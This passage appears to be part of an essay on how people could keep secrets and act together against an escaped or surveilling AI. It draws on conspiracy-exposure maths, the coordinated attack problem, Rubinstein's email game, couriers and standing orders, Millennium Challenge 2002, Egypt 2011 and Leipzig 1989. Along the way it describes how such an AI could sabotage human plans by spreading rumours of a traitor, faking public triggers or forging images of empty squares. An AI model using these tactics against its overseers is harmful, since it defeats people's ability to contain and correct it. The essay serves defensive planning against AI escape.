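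Expelling members can also make the rest less reliable. Grimes argues that rapidly removing conspirators would probably cause panic and disunity, and considers a case in which each remaining member becomes more likely to leak. If a group of 100 has a p of one in a thousand, its weekly risk is 9.5%. If it expels half its members and p doubles for the rest, the risk is still 9.5% (1 − 0.998⁵⁰), even if none of the expelled members ever talks. Grimes had no data on how much expulsions raise the risk, so this example only shows how large the effect would have to be to cancel the benefit.

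The officials could lose more from a false accusation than from a real informant. If they exclude the only person who can sign the order, their plan cannot go ahead. An AI could exploit this by paying somebody to spread a rumour about a traitor, which would be cheaper than recruiting one.

Ignoring suspicions isn't safe either, because a real informant could reveal the hour and the building. The officials can often respond to a suspected leak without deciding who caused it. They can change the detail that may have leaked and tell the new one only to the people who need it. Changing the hour takes one conversation, while an investigation could use up the few days they have. But changing the hour doesn't help if the existence of the plan has leaked.

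### When secrecy stops being a sensible aim

The formula also gives the largest group that can keep a secret at a given level of risk. The table shows this for three values of p per week.

| Weekly p for each member | Largest group with at most a 5% risk over one week | Largest group with at most a 5% risk over four weeks | Largest group with at most a 50% risk over four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
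| One in 100 | 5 | 1 | 17 |
| One in 1,000 | 51 | 12 | 173 |
| One in 10,000 | 512 | 128 | 1,732 |

If the weekly chance of exposure per person (p) is one in a thousand, the dozen officials' combined risk stays just below 5% over four weeks. If their phones and offices are already under close surveillance and p is nearer one in a hundred, their four-week risk is 38%, so they should meet, decide and act within days or give up on surprise.

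A few dozen people might reasonably expect to keep a secret for a week. With several hundred, relying on secrecy is risky and makes sense only if the plan can survive discovery or the group needs just a day or two. Beyond about a thousand people, a plan that takes weeks and depends on secrecy will probably fail unless each member's risk is far below one in a thousand.

To keep the risk of exposure at or below 5% over four weeks, a million strikers would each need a p of about one in 78 million per week. That is about a sixth of Grimes's lowest estimate, which came from employees no AI was watching. The strikers should therefore give up secrecy from the start and plan open mass action, which would let them recruit in public without dividing into cells. They could still share a few details only within a small group, such as the names of engineers who have privately promised to help, as long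 as the strike doesn't depend on those details.

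## Acting at the same time without a network

A million strikers who have given up secrecy can print the date on every leaflet, but each still has to decide whether to walk out. A worker is fairly safe if a million others strike with her, but she will probably lose her job if only six do. She may know the date and support the demand but still go to work, because she can't tell how many colleagues have seen the leaflet or whether they expect her to join. The officials face the same difficulty if engineers at several sites have to act at the same moment.

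These people have a shared plan but lack common knowledge of it. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

### Two commanders and a messenger

Computer scientists study this difficulty as the coordinated attack problem. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, describe two generals camped on separate hilltops, with the enemy in the valley below. The generals win if both attack at once, but a general who attacks alone loses. They have no plan yet, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only through a messenger, who takes an hour to cross and may get lost or captured.

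1. General A sends the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. B now knows the plan, but A doesn't know that B knows, so A won't attack.
2. B sends back a confirmation, and it arrives. A now knows that B knows. But B can't tell whether the confirmation arrived, and B knows that A won't attack without it, so B won't attack.
3. A confirms the confirmation. Now A is the one who can't tell whether the last message arrived.

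Each delivery adds one level of "A knows that B knows", and no finite number of levels amounts to common knowledge.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that some number of delivered messages were enough, and take the smallest such number. It can't be zero, because B would never have heard of the attack. Whoever sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals only ever attack together, the other general must attack even if it didn't arrive. One fewer message would therefore have been enough, which contradicts the assumption that the number was the smallest.

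In the puzzle, the generals can't attack even though every message gets through, because a message could have failed. *Common knowledge revisited* states the general result that, where delivery isn't guaranteed, nothing becomes common knowledge unless it would have been common knowledge without any messages. If the generals had agreed to attack at dawn while they were still together, they wouldn't have needed to send messages.

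### Why almost common knowledge can fail

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that ten confirmations may be no better than none, even though they seem close enough to certainty.

His game can be retold with two engineers, Ann and Ben, who can each cut one of a data centre's two network cables. On an ordinary day, they should both do nothing. If an AI has escaped, they should both cut, and each gains 10 points if they do. An engineer who cuts alone loses 15 points, because the AI leaves by the other cable and knows who tried to stop it. An engineer who does nothing loses no points. Only Ann can tell which kind of day it is. If the AI has escaped, her machine automatically sends Ben a message, his machine confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a 10% chance of getting lost. The chance of an ordinary day is 51%, as in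 the worked example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*.

If Ben hears nothing, there is a 91% chance that it's an ordinary day (0.51 ÷ (0.51 + 0.49 × 0.1)), so he waits.

Now suppose Ann knows the AI has escaped but receives no confirmation. Either her message got lost (10%), or it arrived and Ben's confirmation got lost (90% × 10% = 9%). Given that she received no confirmation, there is a 53% chance that her message got lost and Ben is waiting. Even if Ben would certainly cut after receiving her message, she expects to lose about three points by cutting (0.47 × 10 − 0.53 × 15), so she waits too.

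If Ben gets Ann's message but no reply to his confirmation, he makes the same calculation about her. His confirmation is slightly more likely to have been lost than her reply, and if so, she is waiting. The same reasoning applies after each further message, so they never cut, however many messages arrive.

The result depends on both engineers following every step of the argument, which few real engineers would do after ten confirmations. But the fear of acting alone is realistic, and the game shows that more confirmations don't necessarily remove it.

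Ann and Ben would do better with fewer messages, because the plan with automatic confirmations never works. Suppose they agree beforehand that Ann will send one message and cut, and that Ben will cut if he receives it, without sending a confirmation. If he receives the message, he knows that Ann is cutting, so he has good reason to join her. There is a 90% chance that he will, so Ann expects to gain 7.5 points (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 15).

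The generals can't use this rule because they insist on certainty. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* points out that the usual story leaves out what each outcome is worth to the generals. Once planners put even a rough value on success and on failure, they can decide how much risk to accept.

### Sending several couriers

It is practical to send the order by several routes and act without waiting for a reply. If each courier has an 80% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of three independent couriers does is 99.2% (1 − 0.2³). If three couriers go to each of ten sites, the chance that every site receives the order is about 92% (0.992¹⁰).

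More couriers make delivery more likely but also give the AI more people to discover. The last two columns below show the chance that every site gets the order and the AI discovers none of the couriers, calculated with the exposure formula for two values of each courier's risk of discovery.

| Couriers per site | Order reaches one site | Order reaches all ten | All ten, and no discovery at 1 in 1,000 | All ten, and no discovery at 1 in 100 |
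|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 11% | 11% | 10% |
| 2 | 96% | 66% | 65% | 54% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 92% | 90% | 68% |
| 4 | 99.84% | 98% | 95% | 66% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 99.7% | 95% | 60% |

At the lower risk, four or five couriers per site are best. At the higher risk, three are best, and the plan still fails about a third of the time.

The calculation assumes that the couriers fail independently. If there is a 5% chance that something stops all of them, such as a closed bridge or a curfew, adding couriers cannot raise the chance of success above 95%.

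Designing a plan that can tolerate a missing site helps more. If any nine of the ten sites are enough, sending three couriers to each site succeeds 99.7% of the time, as often as sending five when all ten sites are essential. A strike already has this tolerance, but the officials' plan might not, because one uncut cable could be enough for the AI to escape.

### Dates, triggers and standing orders

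Planners can avoid sending a final order by fixing a date, agreeing to act when they see a public signal, or writing instructions that people follow under stated conditions.

| | Fixed date | Public trigger | Standing orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets the moment | A clock | An event that everyone can see or hear | Each holder's judgement that the conditions have arisen |
| What an AI might do | Prepare for the date, if it learns it | See the signal as soon as members do, or fake it | Bring about the conditions, or avoid them |
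| How to cancel | Reach everyone before the date | Withhold the signal, if the planners control it | Reach everyone who holds the orders |

#### A fixed date

When people agree on a date and time together in one room, it is common knowledge among them. To act at the same time, each needs only a watch, preferably one that doesn't set itself over a network.

However, a cancellation can also fail. If the officials cancel an operation at ten sites and send three couriers to each, there is an 8% chance that at least one site doesn't hear and acts alone. The strikers would need about 27 days to pass a cancellation through the relay.

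The further away the date, the more likely the planners are to want to cancel. If there is a 5% chance each week of a change that makes the plan wrong, the chance that it will be wrong when the date comes is 5% for a date one week ahead and 34% for a date eight weeks ahead (1 − 0.95⁸). Planners should therefore choose the earliest date by which word can reach everyone. They could also add a condition that each member can check alone, such as "unless the building is already dark".

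#### A public trigger

A trigger lets planners wait for the right moment and then tell everyone at once. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (2002) describes how Soviet forces began their 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia under cover of an exercise. The officers in charge held sealed orders, which they opened and carried out when they received a single code word. The invasion surprised Western intelligence.

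The code word needed a working radio network. Offline planners would need something like church bells, a factory siren or lights on a hill, which reach a town at most. A signal that covers a country, such as a phrase in a news broadcast, goes through systems that an AI can read and might control. An AI that could only monitor would still receive the phrase at the same time as members. If it had already intercepted the phrase's meaning, it could start responding before they set out. If it controlled the network, it could broadcast the phrase early and see who acted on it.

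Planners can use an event that nobody controls as the signal to act, but it may then start the plan by accident. If a city has a major power cut every two years on average, a plan triggered by one has a 22% chance of starting by mistake within six months. Requiring a second, unrelated sign makes such accidents much rarer, though some members may miss one of the two.

#### Standing orders

The best-known standing orders are the British letters of last resort. Forces News describes them as identical handwritten notes from the prime minister to the commanders of the country's four nuclear-armed submarines. Each is kept in a safe inside another safe and tells the commander what to do if a nuclear attack has destroyed Britain and killed everyone in authority. The prime minister doesn't have to contact the submarine on the day of the attack, and an AI reading every government computer would find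 no copy of the instructions if nobody had typed them up. Pashby's *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held* reports that the Ministry of Defence said in July 2026, in reply to a freedom of information request, that it held no information on the options open to a prime minister.

Whoever writes such a letter has to guess at the circumstances, and the reader can't ask what it means. Changing the letter is slow, because somebody has to replace four pieces of paper by hand and presumably can't reach a submarine already at sea. In 2026 Britain got its sixth prime minister in ten years, so its standing orders can go out of date fairly often. Thin Pinstriped Line's *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* (2024) argues that the letters matter far less than people assume. Nobody has had to act on one, so they are evidence that a government can issue such orders but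 not that the orders would work.

The letters also have the wrong trigger for this scenario. They apply when contact is lost, but monitored lines keep working. Standing orders for the officials would need a different trigger, such as two named experts telling the engineer in person that the AI has escaped.

According to Just Security's *What A War Game Already Told Us About Iran*, each of the 31 provincial commands of Iran's Revolutionary Guards had authority in advance to launch weapons. The units kept fighting after American and Israeli attacks killed the supreme leader in the opening days of the 2026 war. The foreign minister described them as isolated and "acting on pre-delegated orders". But such units may also keep fighting after their government wants them to stop. These were trained soldiers in an organisation that had prepared for nearly four decades, so a dozen officials with a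 month's notice are unlikely to match them.

### The Millennium Challenge war game

In the summer of 2002, the US military tested several of these methods against a technologically superior opponent in Millennium Challenge, a largely simulated war game that cost $250 million. An American force called Blue fought Red, a force modelled on a Persian Gulf state and commanded by Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general. The Pentagon released part of Van Riper's after-action report in 2024, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed U.S. Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024).

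Van Riper assumed that Blue could intercept anything electronic. He reported in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2002) that Red sent its most sensitive messages by courier and discouraged phone calls except for routine traffic, which it encoded. Control towers flashed lights to aircraft preparing for takeoff so that pilots could stay off the radio. Red relied mainly on orders that stated an aim and left the method to the unit, and on commanders who had known one another long enough to guess what the others would do.

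According to the U.S. Naval Institute, small boats prepared for the surprise attack by moving around near the American ships until their presence seemed normal. They attacked when the call to prayer on government radio contained a code word. Van Riper adds that Red had rehearsed the day before its strike with about two thirds of the planned aircraft, and that Blue didn't react. The attack defeated the simulated battle group in ten minutes.

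The umpires then reversed most of the losses because Blue needed ships to continue. From 29 July they increasingly dictated what Red did, and Van Riper says Blue no longer faced an opponent who could win. The game therefore offers some evidence about a prepared first strike, but almost none about whether couriers could sustain a long campaign.

Even the evidence about the first strike is open to doubt. Critics complain that the simulated messengers delivered orders instantly, as though by radio. In the forum thread *Could I get the Straight Dope on the Millennium Challenge 2002?*, someone who says he is a controller at a NATO training centre doubts that the software of the time could represent messengers or coded prayers. He thinks somebody probably just removed the ships from the simulation and used the messengers to justify it.

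The delay would matter more for some tasks than for others. A motorcyclist averaging 60 kilometres an hour takes two hours to cover 120 kilometres. That hardly matters if he is carrying orders for an attack the next morning, but the reply to a question about where the American ships have just gone would take four hours to come back, and by then they may be somewhere else. The U.S. Naval Institute similarly says that messengers can deliver orders for a set-piece attack, but a force that relies on them afterwards will keep reacting to events that are already over. It suggests that this may have happened to the Taliban, who turned to messengers in 2001 when they realised their radios were insecure.

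Blue also made mistakes that an AI might avoid. Its own database described how Red communicated, but Blue still expected that once it had destroyed enough equipment, Red would switch to phones that Blue could intercept. An AI would probably search its records more thoroughly. To prevent coded messages in broadcasts, Blue destroyed all three radio and television stations in the area. If planners use a public broadcast as their trigger, an AI with network control would probably do something similar, but less conspicuously.

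### The Egyptian communications shutdown of 2011

On 28 January 2011, during mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak, the Egyptian government cut off mobile phones and the internet. Navid Hassanpour, then a graduate student at Yale, used the shutdown as a natural experiment, an event that changes one condition as a researcher might have done on purpose. The Benton Institute's *In Unsettled Times, Media Can Be a Call to Action* says he wanted to know whether the shutdown had been a smart decision.

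He combined the Egyptian case with a mathematical model. As Slee (2011) explains in a critical note on the conference paper, each person in the model joins a protest once enough of their neighbours in a network have joined, and a few people protest without waiting for anyone. Suppose five neighbours will join once they see 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 others protesting, respectively. The first goes out, the second follows, and soon all five are protesting. If the second person needs to see two others instead of one, the protest stops at one person, even though the five are almost as willing as before.

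Hassanpour concluded that the shutdown made the unrest worse, according to Gizmodo's *Shutting Down the Internet Only Accelerates Revolutions*. He argued that people who can follow events on a screen have less reason to go and look for themselves. Hot Air's *Study* (2011) quotes his claim that social media can "discourage face-to-face communication and mass presence in the streets".

The timing makes this hard to prove. 28 January was a Friday, and organisers had already called for large protests after midday prayers. The government presumably cut the network because it expected them, so the protests might have grown anyway. There is no way to know how many people would have protested if the phones had stayed on. Egyptians also got news from satellite television and a face-to-face "grapevine", both of which *Egypt's Media Ecology in a Time of Revolution* emphasises. The shutdown may also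 have angered people, which would have increased turnout for a different reason. Because small changes in the model's thresholds can decide whether a protest spreads, one uprising can't show which explanation is right.

The study applies only partly to this scenario, because a monitoring AI leaves the phones on. If Hassanpour is right, an AI that wanted people to stay at home would have a good reason to leave them on. The strikers would then have to persuade sympathisers who could follow the strike on their phones without joining it.

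### The Leipzig demonstrations of 1989

The Monday demonstrations in the East German city of Leipzig show how people can coordinate while a secret police force watches them. A small congregation had met at St Nicholas' Church every Monday since the early 1980s to pray for peace, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!*. Anyone who wanted to join therefore knew where and when to go. About 1,200 people gathered there on 4 September 1989.

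Three weeks later, police blocked the roads to the market after the prayers. The crowd went another way, met people who had been waiting in the side streets, and marched along the city's ring road. Museum in der Runden Ecke's *September 25, 1989* puts the number at about 5,000 and says that the police, apparently surprised, did not intervene. By 6 November, a few days before the Berlin Wall fell, turnout was above 300,000, so the crowd had roughly doubled every week for six weeks.

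In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, Lohmann analysed turnout at 42 Monday demonstrations between 1989 and 1991, which she divides into five cycles. She interprets them as an informational cascade. Each East German knew something about how bad the regime was but couldn't easily find out what others knew. Every demonstration made some of this knowledge public, and people used it to decide whether to come the following Monday.

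In the model behind this interpretation, the effect of a protest depends mainly on how turnout compares with what people expected. *Rationality, Revolution and Revolt* explains that a few protesters can sometimes change public opinion, while a movement can collapse after a huge turnout. If everyone expects 10,000 people and 50,000 come, opponents of the regime learn that they have more support than they thought, but the same turnout is discouraging if everyone expected 100,000. Participation by people with moderate views is crucial. Neighbours learn little from seeing a lifelong dissident march, because he would do so in any case, but they will notice if a cautious dentist from their building joins in.

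Chronik der Wende's *Monday demonstrations* points to other causes: reform in the Soviet Union, the growing number of people fleeing East Germany that summer, and the relative protection of church premises. Each of these could have raised turnout week after week even if nobody had learned anything from the size of the crowd. The rising turnout could therefore have come from a cascade or from anger that was growing for other reasons.

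The threat of force also mattered. Lohmann (1997) recalls in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* that half a million East Germans joined a revolt in June 1953 and the state crushed it. More people joined that revolt than marched in Leipzig on its largest Monday, so numbers alone can't explain why 1989 ended differently.

### Why open gatherings help

Halpern and Moses use a puzzle about muddy children to explain what a crowd adds. Alice and Bob both have muddy foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Both know that at least one of them is muddy. But Alice doesn't know that Bob knows, because she thinks she may be clean, in which case he would see no mud. If their father says aloud that at least one of them is muddy, they learn nothing new about the mud, but each now knows that the other knows. When he asks whether either can prove that they are muddy, both say no.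 Alice realises that Bob would have said yes if she were clean, so she must be muddy, and Bob works out the same about himself. If the father had told each child privately, neither could have worked it out.

A hundred workers may each read a leaflet at home without knowing whether the others have read it, just as someone told in private doesn't know who else has been told. If the same hundred hear the date read out in a hall, each sees the others hear it, so nobody has to send a confirmation. An informant in the hall can report the date, but the workers will still know that the others heard it.

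Holding a thousand town meetings instead of one large gathering would leave the strikers in each town unsure about the rest. *Faulty Communication* finds that Rubinstein's result can hold even when there are more than two players and they meet in public, as long as they never all meet together. The strikers could reduce this uncertainty by sending a few people to watch the meeting in the next town, though in theory they would never remove it entirely.

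A regular gathering also makes it easier to change the plan. If the strikers meet every Monday in their own towns and the organisers can send somebody to each meeting, they can announce a new date within about a week instead of passing it down the relay for a month. People can also try again the Monday after a disappointing first meeting, whereas a single strike date gives them only one attempt.

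All this depends on conditions that the organisers don't control. People need a place they can reach and, before the first meeting, some reason to expect that others will come. An AI that knows the time and place can prepare, and if it can forge messages, it can send fake pictures of an empty square to people who stayed at home. The plan also fails if those in power are willing and able to break up the crowd by force. In Leipzig, that depended on the police and the people who gave them orders. An AI that still needed human police would depend on them in the same way, but one with enough armed robots would not.
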